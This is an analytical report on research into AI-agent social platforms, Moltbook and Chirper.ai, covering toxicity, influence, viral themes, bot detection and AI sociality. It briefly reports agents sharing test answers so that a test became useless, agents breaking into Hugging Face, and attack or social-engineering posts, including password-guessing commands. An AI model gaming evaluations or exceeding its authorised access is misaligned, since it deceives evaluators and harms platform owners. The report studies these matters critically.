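Some of the dropout had a technical cause. The largest group of stopped agents in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data was last active around 1 or 2 February, the days of the outage, after which an agent could return only if its owner reconnected it. Zerhoudi and colleagues instead describe this group as newcomers who didn't stay. Li found that 75.4% of the agents first classed as autonomous, because they posted at regular intervals, were missing from the later data. An agent on a timer couldn't reconnect itself after losing its credentials, and an inattentive owner may not have noticed that it had stopped.

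## Chirper.ai, an earlier AI-only platform

Chirper.ai opened in April 2023, almost three years before Moltbook, and resembles X (formerly Twitter) more than Reddit. Language models run all of its accounts, which write short posts, reply, like and follow one another. Researchers have its follow network, which Moltbook's API doesn't provide in full, and about a year of its posts, so they can look for slow changes in behaviour that the early Moltbook studies were too short to show.

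### Assigned characters and one operator

A person creates an account, known as a Chirper, by writing a short description of a character. The platform's model turns this into a backstory and a profile, and the platform then runs the account. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) describes the process. At each step, the platform prompts the model to choose from a list of actions, such as posting, replying, following an account, searching posts or the web, and looking up trending topics. Each account also has a memory of its past posts and actions.

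Chirper.ai's operator runs the models, whereas a Moltbook agent's owner picks the model and writes the instructions. A Chirper.ai account's only job is to act in character, while Moltbook agents often have other work to do. *Harm in AI-Driven Societies* (Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara, 2026) lists ten models that Chirper.ai has used. Nous-Capybara, an open model, wrote 48% of the content, GPT-3.5 Turbo 34.7% and GPT-4 0.3%.

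After setting up an account, creators can also direct their Chirpers to comment on specific posts, according to *Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025). Replies on Chirper.ai are therefore not always autonomous, although papers about the platform usually describe the accounts that way.

### The Masquerade-23 dataset

*Are you in a Masquerade?* (Li, Yang and Zhao, 2023) introduced Masquerade-23, the first large dataset from Chirper.ai. It covers April to June 2023, when the platform ran on ChatGPT. One part is a sweep of the site, with 544,619 posts from 36,762 accounts. The other contains the histories of 32,232 accounts, with 1,867,774 posts and 512,777 other actions.

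Chirpers repeated themselves more than people did. The average cosine similarity between posts by the same account was 0.453, compared with 0.321 for people on Twitter and 0.305 for conventional bots. The assigned characters probably contributed, since 58% of Chirpers' posts shared a keyword with the account's self-description, compared with 10% of people's posts.

The accounts also missed major news. When the Wagner mercenary group mutinied in Russia in June 2023, daily Twitter posts on the topic #Russia rose from about 0.5 million to nearly 3.5 million. Daily posts on the topic on Chirper.ai stayed at around 110, even though the platform prompted accounts to look for trends.

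The study measured toxicity mainly with Google's Perspective API, a classifier that scores texts from 0 to 1. More than 97% of posts scored below 0.5. Sexual harassment made up 38.5% of the toxic behaviour, threats 21.4%, trolling 13.7% and hatred of particular groups 6.3%. A language model refused when the researchers asked it directly for racist posts, but some Chirpers wrote such posts, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

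The paper also states that over 99% of accounts never posted anything toxic, which is hard to believe. If 2% of the posts in the account histories were toxic, fewer than 1% of accounts would have written all 37,000 toxic posts, or at least 115 each. The average account wrote only 58 posts of any kind. The 99% figure probably refers to accounts' average toxicity scores, which the paper also calculates.

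### Do linked accounts grow more alike?

Hashemi and Macy studied 7 million English posts by 32,000 accounts from April 2023 to May 2024. They averaged the embeddings of each account's posts and compared accounts across the follow network. Accounts were 1.22 times as similar to members of their own network community as to random outsiders. They were also 1.91 times as likely to follow similar accounts. Accounts becoming alike only after connecting could explain the first result but not the second, which measured similarity at the moment of following.

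This is good evidence of homophily, the tendency to connect with similar accounts, but it doesn't show that Chirpers prefer similar accounts. Chirpers find one another partly by searching for words and browsing trends. One that writes about cats and searches for them will mostly find other accounts that write about cats, so the pattern would look like homophily even if it followed accounts from its search results at random.

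Chirpers tend to connect with accounts similar to them in politics and toxicity, but less than people do. The assortativity coefficient measures this tendency. It is 0 when links are random and 1 when accounts link only to others of the same kind. For political leaning, it is 0.13 on Chirper.ai and 0.58 in a human network. For having posted something toxic, it is 0.064 on Chirper.ai, and 0.125 and 0.150 in two Twitter datasets.

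The similarity between connected accounts also rose about sixfold over a year of being connected, including among 4,805 accounts that had no backstory. Over the same period, posts drifted away from the backstories. Hashemi and Macy consider this consistent with social influence but acknowledge that their study is descriptive and can't establish the cause.

Accounts could also converge because the platform switched between models during the year. Two accounts moved to the same model may start to sound alike without reading each other. Comparing connected pairs with unconnected pairs over the same months would help separate these explanations.

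Another test suggests that neighbours add only a little information. A classifier given only an account's backstory predicted whether the account's posts about humans were mostly positive or negative with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 80.1. Adding the neighbours' posts and opinions raised the score to 83.3. Part of that gain may come from homophily, the tendency of similar accounts to follow one another.

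### Gendered language from week to week

Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, tried to separate accounts' tendency to choose similar accounts from their tendency to become similar to the accounts they choose. They report raw data of more than 140 million posts from about 70,000 accounts. Coppolillo and colleagues obtained only 10.4 million posts and comments from about 75,000 accounts, so the 140 million figure may include other records or be a mistake. The main analysis by Fadaei and colleagues uses about 1.5 million original posts by 20,000 English-language accounts, from May 2023 to April 2024.

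GPT-4o mini scored the language of each account's posts, one week at a time, from 0 (most masculine) to 100 (most feminine). The scores often moved back and forth, and the paper calls the agents' gender performance fluid. Some of the movement is probably noise, because a week may contain only a few posts on one subject.

Every week, accounts tended to follow others with similar gender scores. This tendency nearly disappeared in randomised networks that preserved each account's number of followers and follows. Shared subjects could still explain the tendency. If accounts that write about cars follow one another, and the model scores car talk as masculine, the network will look sorted by gender.

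Fadaei and colleagues then modelled which new links formed. In the first eight weeks, a difference of one standard deviation in gender score reduced the odds of a new link by 17.5%. The effect wasn't significant in weeks 9 to 16, reversed in weeks 17 to 32, and returned towards the end. They suggest that similarity mattered less as the network became denser. The platform also changed models around July 2023, during weeks 9 to 16, which may have contributed to these shifts.

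For influence, they modelled each account's weekly change in score:

change = φ × (own score last week) + γ × (average score of followed accounts last week) + account effect + week effect + error

Here φ measures an account's return to its usual level, and γ measures whether it moves towards the accounts it follows. The account effect allows for lasting differences between accounts. The week effect removes anything that shifts all accounts equally, including a new model if it affected them all the same way.

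The estimates of γ were near zero or insignificant early on. They were positive and significant only in weeks 33 to 48, roughly mid-December 2023 to the end of March 2024. A second version of the model, designed to control for already similar accounts following each other, gave the same result for those weeks. This is stronger evidence of influence than the rising similarity between neighbours, but it covers one trait and about four months.

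### Toxic posts and toxic characters

Hashemi and Macy found that 31% of accounts had posted something toxic at least once, again using a Perspective score of 0.5 as the threshold. That share depends heavily on how much each account posts. If each post had a 0.17% chance of being toxic, an account with about 220 posts, the average in their data, would have a 31% chance of posting something toxic at least once.

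*Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network* covers 65,856 accounts and 7.8 million posts and comments, 1.3% of which were toxic by the same threshold. If every account had written 220 posts at that rate, 94% would have written something toxic. The two datasets differ, but the gap between 94% and 31% suggests that a minority of accounts wrote most of the toxic texts.

The descriptions that people wrote for their Chirpers explain much of this concentration. About 15% of descriptions were abusive, and the paper's counts imply that these accounts wrote 56% of the harassing texts, about seven times as many per account as the rest. Of the 55,928 accounts with harmless descriptions, 17,340 still posted something abusive. That is 31%, the same figure as Hashemi and Macy's, but the two use different measures.

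On average, 16.7% of the comments under an abusive post were abusive, compared with 2.0% under other posts. But because most posts were harmless, 83% of abusive comments appeared under harmless ones.

Coppolillo and colleagues argue that repeated exposure to toxic posts makes agents more toxic. They couldn't see what an agent had read, so they measured exposure by counting the posts it had replied to. They classed the top 10% of texts by toxicity score as toxic. They then used the number of toxic posts an agent had answered to predict whether it had ever written a toxic reply. Their predictions were 87% accurate, compared with 61% for always guessing "yes".

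The prediction may mostly reflect how active an agent is, because an agent that writes more replies will answer more toxic posts and have more chances to write something toxic. The number of toxic posts answered correlates more strongly with the number of non-toxic replies (0.957) than with the number of toxic ones (0.749). Comparing agents with the same total number of replies would better test whether exposure has an effect.

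In a small experiment, Hashemi and Macy asked 500 Chirpers that had posted toxic content whether they would share the same post again. Those first told to consider the post's possible harm were 43% less willing. The experiment measured only what the agents said they would do, so it doesn't show that this instruction would reduce toxic posting.

### Comparing Chirper.ai with Moltbook

| Measure | Chirper.ai | Moltbook | Same method? |
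|---|---|---|---|
| Average weekly movement of a word in embedding space | 0.135 | 0.226 | Yes |
| A word's 25 nearest neighbours that remain a week later | about 8 | about 11 | Yes |
| Toxic texts | 1.3% | 1.8% to 3.7% | No, different definitions |
| Links returned | 42.8% of follows | 1% to 20% of replies | No, different links |

The first two rows are from Lin and colleagues, who applied the same method to both platforms. They conclude that Chirper.ai's results are in the same direction as Moltbook's. But words on Chirper.ai moved only slightly more than on Reddit (0.120), so the very large movements on Moltbook don't clearly recur there. Chirper.ai ran on a single model during the weeks they studied, which may have kept its word use steadier.

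Chirper.ai scores lower than Moltbook on preserved neighbours, but so do seven of the eight subreddits that Lin and colleagues analysed separately. Four of those seven score lower than Chirper.ai, so a low score isn't peculiar to agents. Lin and colleagues also estimate that the correlation between a word's successive movements is about as low on Chirper.ai as on Moltbook, but they consider this estimate only indicative because they had just five movements per word.

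Toxic comments cluster under toxic posts on both Chirper.ai and Moltbook. On Chirper.ai, the average share of abusive comments is about eight times as high under abusive posts as under others, and on Moltbook, toxic comments appear under toxic posts nearly ten times as often as chance would predict. On both platforms, this could be partly because comments share a subject with the post they reply to.

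Agents on different platforms seem to differ in how much they disclose about themselves. On average, 42% of a Chirper's posts contained personal information such as a job or a location, compared with 23% for people on Mastodon, a site similar to X. Moltbook posts use "I" far less than Reddit posts do. The characters assigned to Chirpers are a likely reason for the difference, since their disclosures of age, education, job and location were statistically related to what their descriptions contained, while OpenClaw agents usually have tasks rather than fictional backgrounds.

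Chirpers also mentioned many accounts that didn't exist. *Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network* found 232,858 mentions of accounts outside its dataset, and 99.83% of these were to nonexistent accounts. The paper's summary gives this percentage for all mentions, which overstates the problem because mentions of accounts in the dataset were valid.

The findings on Moltbook and Chirper.ai appear to conflict most on influence. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, one study found that Moltbook was "socially hollow", while both year-long studies of Chirper.ai found signs of influence. But the Moltbook study covered less than two weeks, and on Chirper.ai the influence on gendered language became significant only after more than seven months. Moltbook's result is therefore what one would expect from the Chirper.ai data for such a young platform.

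Scale probably doesn't explain the difference. The Moltbook study had fewer than 39,000 active authors, while Chirper.ai had roughly 65,000 agents, and even the eight-month corpus has less than three times as many active agents as Chirper.ai. The Decoder wrote that Moltbook was several orders of magnitude larger, but these counts don't support that.

Models, prompts and platform design all differ between the two sites, so a simple comparison can't show which of them matters. The evidence is strongest for prompts, because Chirpers with abusive descriptions wrote far more harassing texts than others on the same platform. The role of the model is less clear. Coppolillo and colleagues considered the mix of models too uneven for a detailed analysis, but many accounts kept their characters when the model changed in July 2023, so one could compare their posts before and after the switch. Testing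 the effect of memory would require running the same characters on the same model with and without access to their past posts and actions.

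## Viral posts, the base rate and the question of who wrote them

Four kinds of post made Moltbook famous in its first days. Agents founded Crustafarianism, a religion about lobsters and moulting. They also wrote manifestos against humanity, discussed private languages that people couldn't read, and wondered whether they were conscious. Two studies counted such posts. Zhang and colleagues examined a total of 137,485 posts up to 5 February. Li examined 226,938 up to 10 February, and compared posts from before the shutdown on 31 January with posts from after the restart on 3 February.

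| Theme | Zhang and colleagues | Li, before the shutdown | Li, after the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crustafarianism | 0.11% | 0.51% | 0.18% |
| Anti-human posts | 0.47% | 0.43% | 0.06% |
| Private languages | not counted | 0.75% | 0.48% |
| Consciousness | 12.9% | 10.2% | 4.0% |

Consciousness was a common subject, but the other three themes each made up less than 1% of posts even at launch. Most of these figures are probably too high, because they come from keyword searches. Li's anti-human keywords include "humans are" and "obsolete", so "my humans are asleep" and "this library is obsolete" both count as anti-human. The private-language keywords include "AI-to-AI", and the consciousness keywords include "existence". Zhang and colleagues' figure for Crustafarianism doesn't come from a keyword search, but covers the 153 posts in the Crustafarianism submolt.

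Zhang and colleagues also found pro-human keywords in 13,644 posts (9.92%) and anti-human keywords in 646, a ratio of 21 to 1. About 90% of posts contain neither kind of keyword, so the ratio doesn't describe the average post. Moltbook's instruction file suggested that agents write about how they had helped their human, which may account for many of the pro-human posts.

One spammer could have changed the ratio greatly. The "No more humans" campaign of 31 January had 5,295 posts, eight times as many as Zhang and colleagues count as anti-human. Either their data lack most of the campaign or their keywords didn't match its posts. Adding those posts would cut the ratio to 2.3 to 1 without any change in the other agents' attitudes.

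### How rare posts become famous

A very rare kind of post can still supply plenty of screenshots. If one post in 10,000 is of that kind, the 4,189,979 posts that De Marzo and colleagues collected should contain about 419 of them:

0.0001 × 4,189,979 ≈ 419

People also choose what to share. If a share *p* of posts is striking, and readers are *k* times as likely to share a striking post as an ordinary one, then the share of striking posts among those shared is

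*pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*)

With *p* at 1 in 10,000 and *k* at 100,000, 91% of the shared posts are striking. Someone who knows Moltbook only from screenshots would then think nearly every post is a manifesto or a prophecy.

The eight-month total can't explain the first headlines, though, because the site was still small. It had 3,130 posts when Willison looked at it on 30 January. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, probably none of them would have been anti-human. At Li's rate of 0.43%, about 13 would have been, which is enough for a news story. The early stories therefore required a rate well above 1 in 10,000, but one well below 1% would have been enough.

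Some of the famous screenshots don't belong in these counts. Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, found that several were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on Moltbook.

### What agents upvoted and discussed

The posts that agents first voted to the top were more practical than the ones people shared. *Best Of Moltbook*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post from the launch days, describes the most upvoted post at that time as an account of a routine coding task. Other agents called it "Brilliant" and "solid work". The second most upvoted post, in Chinese, was about context compression, in which an agent's software shortens the record of its past work to fit a memory limit. Its author had registered a second Moltbook account after forgetting the first.

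Practical subjects were also the most common in later discussions. 10a Labs took 4,943 posts with more than 50 comments each and grouped them by topic. The largest groups were about long-term memory (5.9%), karma (4.0%), the security of shared code (2.3%) and coordination between agents (2.0%). One of the most discussed posts in the data from Mukherjee and colleagues argues that unpredictable agents need predictable feedback loops. It drew 1,288 direct comments from 582 agents, so a single account flooding the thread can't explain the total. However, 10a Labs found that groups about philosophy and identity had more engagement per post than the larger technical groups, so agents also responded to the themes that interested the press.

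More worryingly, Zhang and colleagues report that posts matching their attack patterns draw six times the engagement of other posts, based on average scores of 309.3 and 51.3. For comments, the averages are 8.0 and 3.8, a ratio of about two.

A handful of posts can account for much of this. The four highest-scoring posts in the data, with titles such as "NUCLEAR WAR" and "Awakening to Autonomy", scored between 585,886 and 730,718. Zhang and colleagues class all four as social engineering, but their averages can't include all four as attacks. Their separate averages for crypto and other posts imply an overall mean score of about 62. That mean requires about 5,600 posts to count as attacks, with a combined score of 1.74 million. The four posts total 2.77 million, and any three of them exceed 1.74 million, so at most two can be in the attack group.

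The comparison changes a great deal depending on how many are. Leaving all four posts out of both groups gives these results:

- If the attack average included two of them, the remaining attack posts score 1.2 to 1.9 times as much as other posts.
- If it included one, they score five to six times as much.
- If it included none, they score about ten times as much.

Median scores would be far less sensitive to this problem, but the paper doesn't report them.

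The four huge scores are also poor evidence of what agents like. Three of the posts came from SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan, all among the four accounts Li caught flooding the site with comments. The voting flaw that the agent CircuitDreamer publicised may also have inflated their scores. No post in Zerhoudi and colleagues' later corpus has more than 7,858 upvotes. A manifesto calling for the "total deletion" of human influence scored only 190, although it drew 2,966 comments.

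Zhang and colleagues' examples of attacks include that manifesto and CircuitDreamer's post about the flaw, which drew 9,941 comments. Together the two posts account for about 2.3 of the average 8.0 comments per attack post. Without them the average is 5.7, still one and a half times the average for ordinary posts.

### Li's timing test

Moltbook had no reliable way to keep people from posting. Fortune (2026) quoted Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz, who wrote that the site had "no mechanism to verify whether an ‘agent’ was actually AI". Owners claimed their agents through X. *Behind the Prompt*, by Zerhoudi and colleagues, treats this step as verification of an agent's identity, but it shows only that someone with an X account controls the agent, not whether an AI or a person writes the posts.

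Li tried to detect human involvement from timing. An agent that posts only when its heartbeat runs should leave fairly even gaps between posts, while a person who prompts it now and then will leave uneven ones. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

Li classified agents by the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between their posts, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Agents with a CoV below 0.5 were classed as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. For example, gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours have a CoV of 0.18, while gaps of 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 14 hours have a CoV of 1.44, though both sets average 4 hours. Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this rule, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were ambiguous. The other 82% of agents posted too little to classify.

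The rule can fail to classify agents as autonomous if they run on a timer but don't post every time. If an agent posts at each heartbeat with probability *p* and nobody intervenes, its CoV is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts at a quarter of its heartbeats has a CoV of 0.87, which counts as ambiguous. It would have to post at more than three quarters of them to count as autonomous.

Random skipping alone can't push the CoV above 1, but the shutdown can. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, ten times before the shutdown and ten times after it, would have 18 four-hour gaps and one long one. Li gives the length of the shutdown as 44 hours, but the start and end times in the same paper are almost 68 hours apart. A 68-hour gap would give the agent a CoV of 1.9, so it would count as human-influenced despite its regular schedule. Even a 44-hour gap would give 1.5. Li removed gaps shorter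 than a second but describes no correction for the shutdown. The cut in the heartbeat interval on 5 February, from four hours to 30 minutes, would also have made regular agents look less regular.

An earlier version of the paper, dated 7 February, shows how much the results depend on such choices. In that version, Li used ten days of data and agents with at least three posts, and classed 26.5% of agents as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced. Posts by autonomous agents averaged more comments than posts by human-influenced ones (24.8 and 21.8), whereas in the later version they averaged fewer (14.7 and 24.3).

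The supporting evidence also changed. In the earlier version, irregular agents more often had owners with no followers on X, and their posts scored higher for promotion and other supposed signs of prompting. Neither relationship is statistically significant in the later version. Li acknowledges this and relies mainly on the restart to validate the method.

### The restart as a test

Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand after the shutdown, so Li expected closely supervised agents to return sooner. He found that 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall.

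The comparison is weaker than it looks. The overall figure of 36.9% matches the earlier version's 36.8%, not the later version's 54.8%. The test is also partly circular, because any agent that posted both before and after the shutdown has a long gap that raises its CoV. Early return may show only that an owner was paying attention, and such an owner can reconnect an agent that then chooses all its own subjects.

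Li also gives incompatible accounts of which agents returned first. In one passage, Li writes that the human-influenced agents did, but in another, Li attributes a high share of autonomous agents between 3 and 6 February to their resuming before people did, because they needed no manual reconnection.

### Where the viral themes began

Li applied the timing test to six themes. For each, he found the earliest post or comment with a matching keyword, looked up its author's CoV, and compared how common the theme was before and after the shutdown. He classed a theme as probably human-seeded if the author's CoV was above 1.0 or the theme's share had fallen by more than half.

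| Theme | Timing of the first author | Fall in share | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crypto promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Anti-human posts | Ambiguous (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| "My human" | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Suggested by Moltbook |
| Private languages | Unknown | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

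Li links four of the six themes to people, but only three of them began with an irregular account. Li links the fourth, the anti-human theme, to people because its share fell.

Li emphasises that no viral theme began with a clearly autonomous agent, but only four first authors had a known CoV, and only 15.3% of classifiable agents count as autonomous. Four agents picked at random would include no autonomous one about half the time (0.847<sup>4</sup> = 51%), and at least three of the four would be irregular 39% of the time. So the result is close to what we would expect by chance if viral themes had no particular connection to human prompting.

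Growth in token-minting commands, which contain none of Li's keywords, could also explain the falls in share. If these commands grew from nothing to 60% of posts, every theme's share would fall 2.5-fold even if the topics of the other posts stayed the same. That is almost exactly the fall for consciousness and crypto promotion, and close to the fall for Crustafarianism. Li's corpus lacks most of the minting surge, so the real effect is unknown.

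The anti-human theme fell too far for this explanation to account for all of it. But the theme appeared in 0.43% of posts before the shutdown, or fewer than 200, and a few accounts that never returned could have written many of them. Li also interprets similar falls differently, attributing the 3.9-fold fall in "my human" to a disruption of Moltbook's own suggestions rather than to absent people.

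Accounts of Crustafarianism's origin differ. Its founding post, from 29 January, announced that 63 "Prophet seats" remained, a detail Li considers typical of human creative writing. Astral Codex Ten relays a human's claim that his agent started the religion's submolt "while I slept". Nobody has verified that claim, but language models can easily write absurd theology, so the post's style doesn't show whether a human wrote it.

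### Irregular but automated

In *Autoreflection*, a philosophical study of how agents describe themselves, Lewis (2026) argues that irregular timing can't establish that a human wrote the posts, although regular timing can establish automation. An agent may run outside its schedule because another agent mentioned it or because it is retrying after hitting a rate limit. It may stop because its owner closed the laptop or ran out of credit with the model's provider. It may also read the feed and post nothing.

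Li's first example of the consciousness theme supports this objection. The post, about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, appears to be one that Lewis attributes to an agent called Dominus. On the same night, Dominus posted two comments 0.43 seconds apart, and the second was 601 characters long. Nobody types that fast, so a program must have submitted them, even though Li's method counts the author as irregular.

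Lewis found even stronger signs of automation for eudaemon_0, an agent that wrote mostly about trust and security. It posted 6,224 comments in eleven days, 48% of them less than five seconds after the previous one. Two of its comments, each more than 700 characters long, arrived within a thousandth of a second of each other.

Zerhoudi and colleagues found the same combination among the busiest accounts. Of the 100 most active agents that were still active near the end of the 40-day study period, 99 had irregular timing, because scripts acted in bursts and then paused. Many typically waited less than a minute between actions. The busiest made 58,995 posts and comments, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds.

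This result refutes the general inference that uneven timing means a human is at the keyboard. It doesn't directly contradict Li's classification, though. Zerhoudi and colleagues set the threshold for irregular timing at 0.7 and combined posts with comments, while Li used only posts, to separate scheduled activity from comments that react to other agents. The 100 busiest accounts are also far from typical.

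Lewis goes too far in the other direction by treating signs of machine posting, such as speed, as proof that no person was steering the agent. Speed shows only that a program submitted the text, and the owner could still have told the agent what to write about or supplied the text in advance. Astral Codex Ten describes a range of prompting, from "Post about whatever you want" to a text that the agent posts word for word. When the author asked his own agent to take part, it wrote comments much like the others on the site. An agent can therefore produce the typical comment without a person writing it, but a person could still have written any particular famous post.

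Daily activity patterns don't settle who wrote the posts either. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaks during business hours in North America and Europe, and infer that owners run most agents interactively. But an autonomous agent on a laptop also stops when its owner closes it for the night. Ayan concludes that the data can't separate autonomous agents from those that people direct or operate. The evidence supports that conclusion better than Li's claim that the viral stories were overwhelmingly human-driven.

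### Seventeen thousand owners or a hundred thousand

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reported that 17,000 people were behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of about 88 each. Nagli described the site as "largely humans operating fleets of bots". Zerhoudi and colleagues seem to find the opposite. Of the 106,916 X accounts they counted as linked to agent profiles, only eight had more than one agent, and they conclude that Moltbook had no bot farms.

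Most of the conflict disappears once registered agents are separated from agents that posted. Wiz counted registrations, and a script could register an agent with a single request and no login. Most registered accounts never wrote anything, and these silent accounts made up most of the fleets. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 108,490 profiles, nearly as many as the 120,811 agents that posted in their corpus. Zhang and colleagues' data contain 27,269 agents through 5 February, so 17,000 owners would have averaged only 1.6 active agents each.

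Zerhoudi and colleagues found more owners than Wiz because their data are later. Wiz examined the database around the end of January, while their data run to 9 March and include the minting surge, when tens of thousands of new agents arrived. Li's data end between those dates and show 18,651 owner accounts, close to Wiz's figure.

However, one person can have several X accounts, so if each agent needs its own, someone with 100 agents will look like 100 owners. Of the owner accounts in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 71.1% have neither a profile picture nor a description, and the median account has no followers. Many of these accounts may belong to people who rarely use X, but accounts made only to claim an agent would look the same.

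Agent names suggest that some people ran whole groups of agents. Zhang and colleagues found 141 accounts named "coalition_node_" plus a number, which almost certainly had one operator. Li put 31.0% of the agents from the first ten days into groups with shared base names. That share probably overstates how many had a common owner, because the method ignores endings such as "bot" and "ai" and may group agents that unrelated owners named after GPT. The number of people behind the active agents is therefore lower than the number of X accounts, but nobody has established by how much.

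## What these statistics show about AI sociality and alignment

People have cited Moltbook as proof that AI agents can't form a society, that they are harmless, and that they are turning against their owners. The last two are claims about alignment, or how well an AI system's aims and conduct match what people want from it. All three depend on assumptions that go beyond the measurements.

### Are the agents social?

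The case that they aren't goes as follows:

1. Social beings sustain mutual exchange with one another.
2. Agents on Moltbook don't.
3. So these agents lack sociality.

Holtz defines social behaviour by three things a researcher can count: repeated replies between agents, exchanges that continue inside a thread, and conversations that last beyond one reply to a popular post. A forum can look busy without any of these if many agents react separately to the same post, or post and get no answer. Because threads in the launch data are shallow and agents seldom reply to those who have replied to them, Holtz concludes that Moltbook is either a thin imitation of human online life or a different kind of sociality, but leaves open which.

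Zerhoudi and colleagues use a common definition of a social network site, which requires profiles, lists of connections and a way to browse them. Moltbook has all of these, but they conclude that the features mostly don't do for agents what they do for people. For example, 97.9% of agents never post in a submolt that matches the subject of their profile. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Moltbook's examples send posts to m/general, and an agent that posts only there probably can't count as a match.

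Zhang and colleagues also report what they call the performative identity paradox. They ranked agents by how much the agents use words such as "consciousness" and "autonomy", and found that the top quarter interacted with 38% fewer partners than the next quarter down. But that next quarter had the most partners of the four, so the gap is smaller when the top quarter is compared with either of the others. The ranking may also place agents that rarely post near the top. If it uses the share of an agent's posts that contain such words, an agent whose only post mentions consciousness scores 100%, and agents that post once have few partners whatever they write about.

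Agents engage in mutual exchange far more than chance would produce, but less than people do. In Holtz's network, only 0.2% of all possible links exist, so if agents chose at random whom to answer, others would return about 0.2% of links. The actual share is 19.7%, about 100 times as high. Some of the excess comes from very active accounts, which answer many agents and attract many answers. When researchers measure both groups the same way, Reddit users return links more than twice as often as agents.

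Agents might be capable of exchange even if they showed none on Moltbook. The site's checklist at first had no step for answering replies, although adding one had no visible effect within four days. Memory may also matter, because an agent with no record of talking to another can't seek it out again. Zerhoudi and colleagues write that agents keep no memory between sessions, while De Marzo and colleagues write that they draw on context from earlier interactions. Neither team tested this, and both may be right about some agents, because an OpenClaw agent can save notes. In an earlier simulation cited by Zerhoudi and colleagues, language-model agents with goals and memories organised events and formed relationships. The low figures from Moltbook may therefore not apply to agents set up differently.

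Mutual exchange may also be the wrong requirement for calling agents social. The agents on the small wiki that De Marzo and colleagues studied cooperated without needing it. OpenAI was testing them on timed sequences of questions about public statistics. An agent that had reached the fourth question would write down the earlier questions and its answers, so that another agent still on the second could prepare. Each agent lasted only an hour or two and remembered nothing afterwards, so it had little chance of being helped in return. People do something similar when they write reviews for strangers. Whether this is social depends on the definition, which can't be settled by counting replies. The wiki is also not proof that agents on Moltbook cooperate this way, since they have no common task.

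### Human-like patterns from random choices

The main statistical evidence on the other side is De Marzo and colleagues' eight-month study of Moltbook. A few posts attract most of the discussion and attention fades as a post ages, much as on human platforms. De Marzo and colleagues suggest that individual agents may differ fundamentally from people while their collective behaviour has a similar structure. Such patterns are evidence of sociality only if they are more likely in a social group than in any other:

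odds after = odds before × P(pattern | social) / P(pattern | not social)

If a pattern has a 95% chance of appearing in a social group and a 90% chance of appearing in a group that isn't social, finding it multiplies the odds that the group is social by only about 1.06.

One of the human-like patterns would appear even if no agent ever replied to a comment. For each thread of *n* comments, De Marzo and colleagues take the depth *d* and the width *w*, which is the largest number of comments at any one depth. They find that

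*d* / √*n* ∝ (*w* / √*n*)<sup>−0.97</sup>

and that human discussions on Reddit and Twitter follow the same inverse relationship. In a forum with only direct comments, every thread has a depth of 1 and a width of *n*. The left side is then 1/√*n* and the term in brackets is √*n*, so the exponent is exactly −1. A forum without a single back-and-forth conversation would match the human pattern almost perfectly. De Marzo and colleagues recognise that the pattern on Moltbook arises because threads get wider but hardly any deeper.

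Random choices can also produce a few very popular places and many quiet ones. De Marzo and colleagues simulated the wiki with agents that create a new page 26% of the time and otherwise pick one of the last 100 edits at random and write on that page. At least 20 agents gather on 2.8% of the simulated pages, compared with 3.1% of the real ones. The simulated agents don't take a page's topic or popularity into account, but writing on a page puts it back at the top of the list of edits, so the next agent is more likely to pick it.

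Holtz also points out that short paths between agents do not show that the agents are social, because a sparse network with a few long-range links will have short paths either way. Any two agents in the launch data are 2.91 steps apart on average, slightly closer than Facebook users were in the early 2010s.

Random copying also reproduces how baby names and pop songs gain and lose popularity among people, who are social, so a pattern that copying can explain is evidence neither for nor against sociality. Reciprocity is more informative, because agents choosing partners at random would rarely produce it.

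### Is the forum harmless?

A reassuring argument starts from the toxicity counts:

1. Harmful text is rare on Moltbook.
2. Agents that rarely write harmful text are well aligned.
3. So the agents on Moltbook are well aligned.

Whether harmful text is rare depends on the definition. The largest study puts 3.1% of texts in its toxic category but 27.6% in its three harmful categories together. Even if harmful posts are rare, they can do serious damage. Suppose that out of 100,000 posts, 3,000 are insults that each do one unit of harm, and one leads an agent to empty its owner's bank account, which does 10,000 units. That one post does more than three times as much harm as all the insults combined, but it would barely change the average toxicity score.

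Agents can also behave badly while writing politely. The wiki agents passed one another the answers to a test, which makes the test useless. Yet they wrote mostly about questions, answers, links and workarounds, and a toxicity classifier would probably flag little of it. De Marzo and colleagues add that agents from the same OpenAI infrastructure broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

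Alarming text doesn't prove that anything happened. Zerhoudi and colleagues searched Moltbook for posts about cyberattacks and grouped 587 of them by similarity. One group has 11 nearly identical posts with a command for guessing passwords on remote machines. In another, 15 posts repeat a command that fails each time with the same error message because it lacks a required setting. The repeated error suggests that a program ran the command, but a language model could also have generated the output without running anything. The two largest groups discuss how far the agents in an attack system should trust one another and which tools each should be allowed to use, which are normal subjects for professional security testers.

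It is also unclear whose alignment the text would reveal. Only 1.5% of agents name their language model in their profile. Of those, 89% name Claude, but the agents that don't name a model may use different ones. Their instructions are also mostly unknown, apart from those in Moltbook's own files, which include "be the friend who shows up". An agent that is friendly under that instruction may behave differently under another. Brach and colleagues attribute the mild tone to training that rewards agreeable answers, and call the agents' conversation "a game of mimicry". This is plausible, but they didn't know which models the agents used or what instructions the owners gave, so they couldn't separate the effects of training from those of instructions.

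### Leaked credentials

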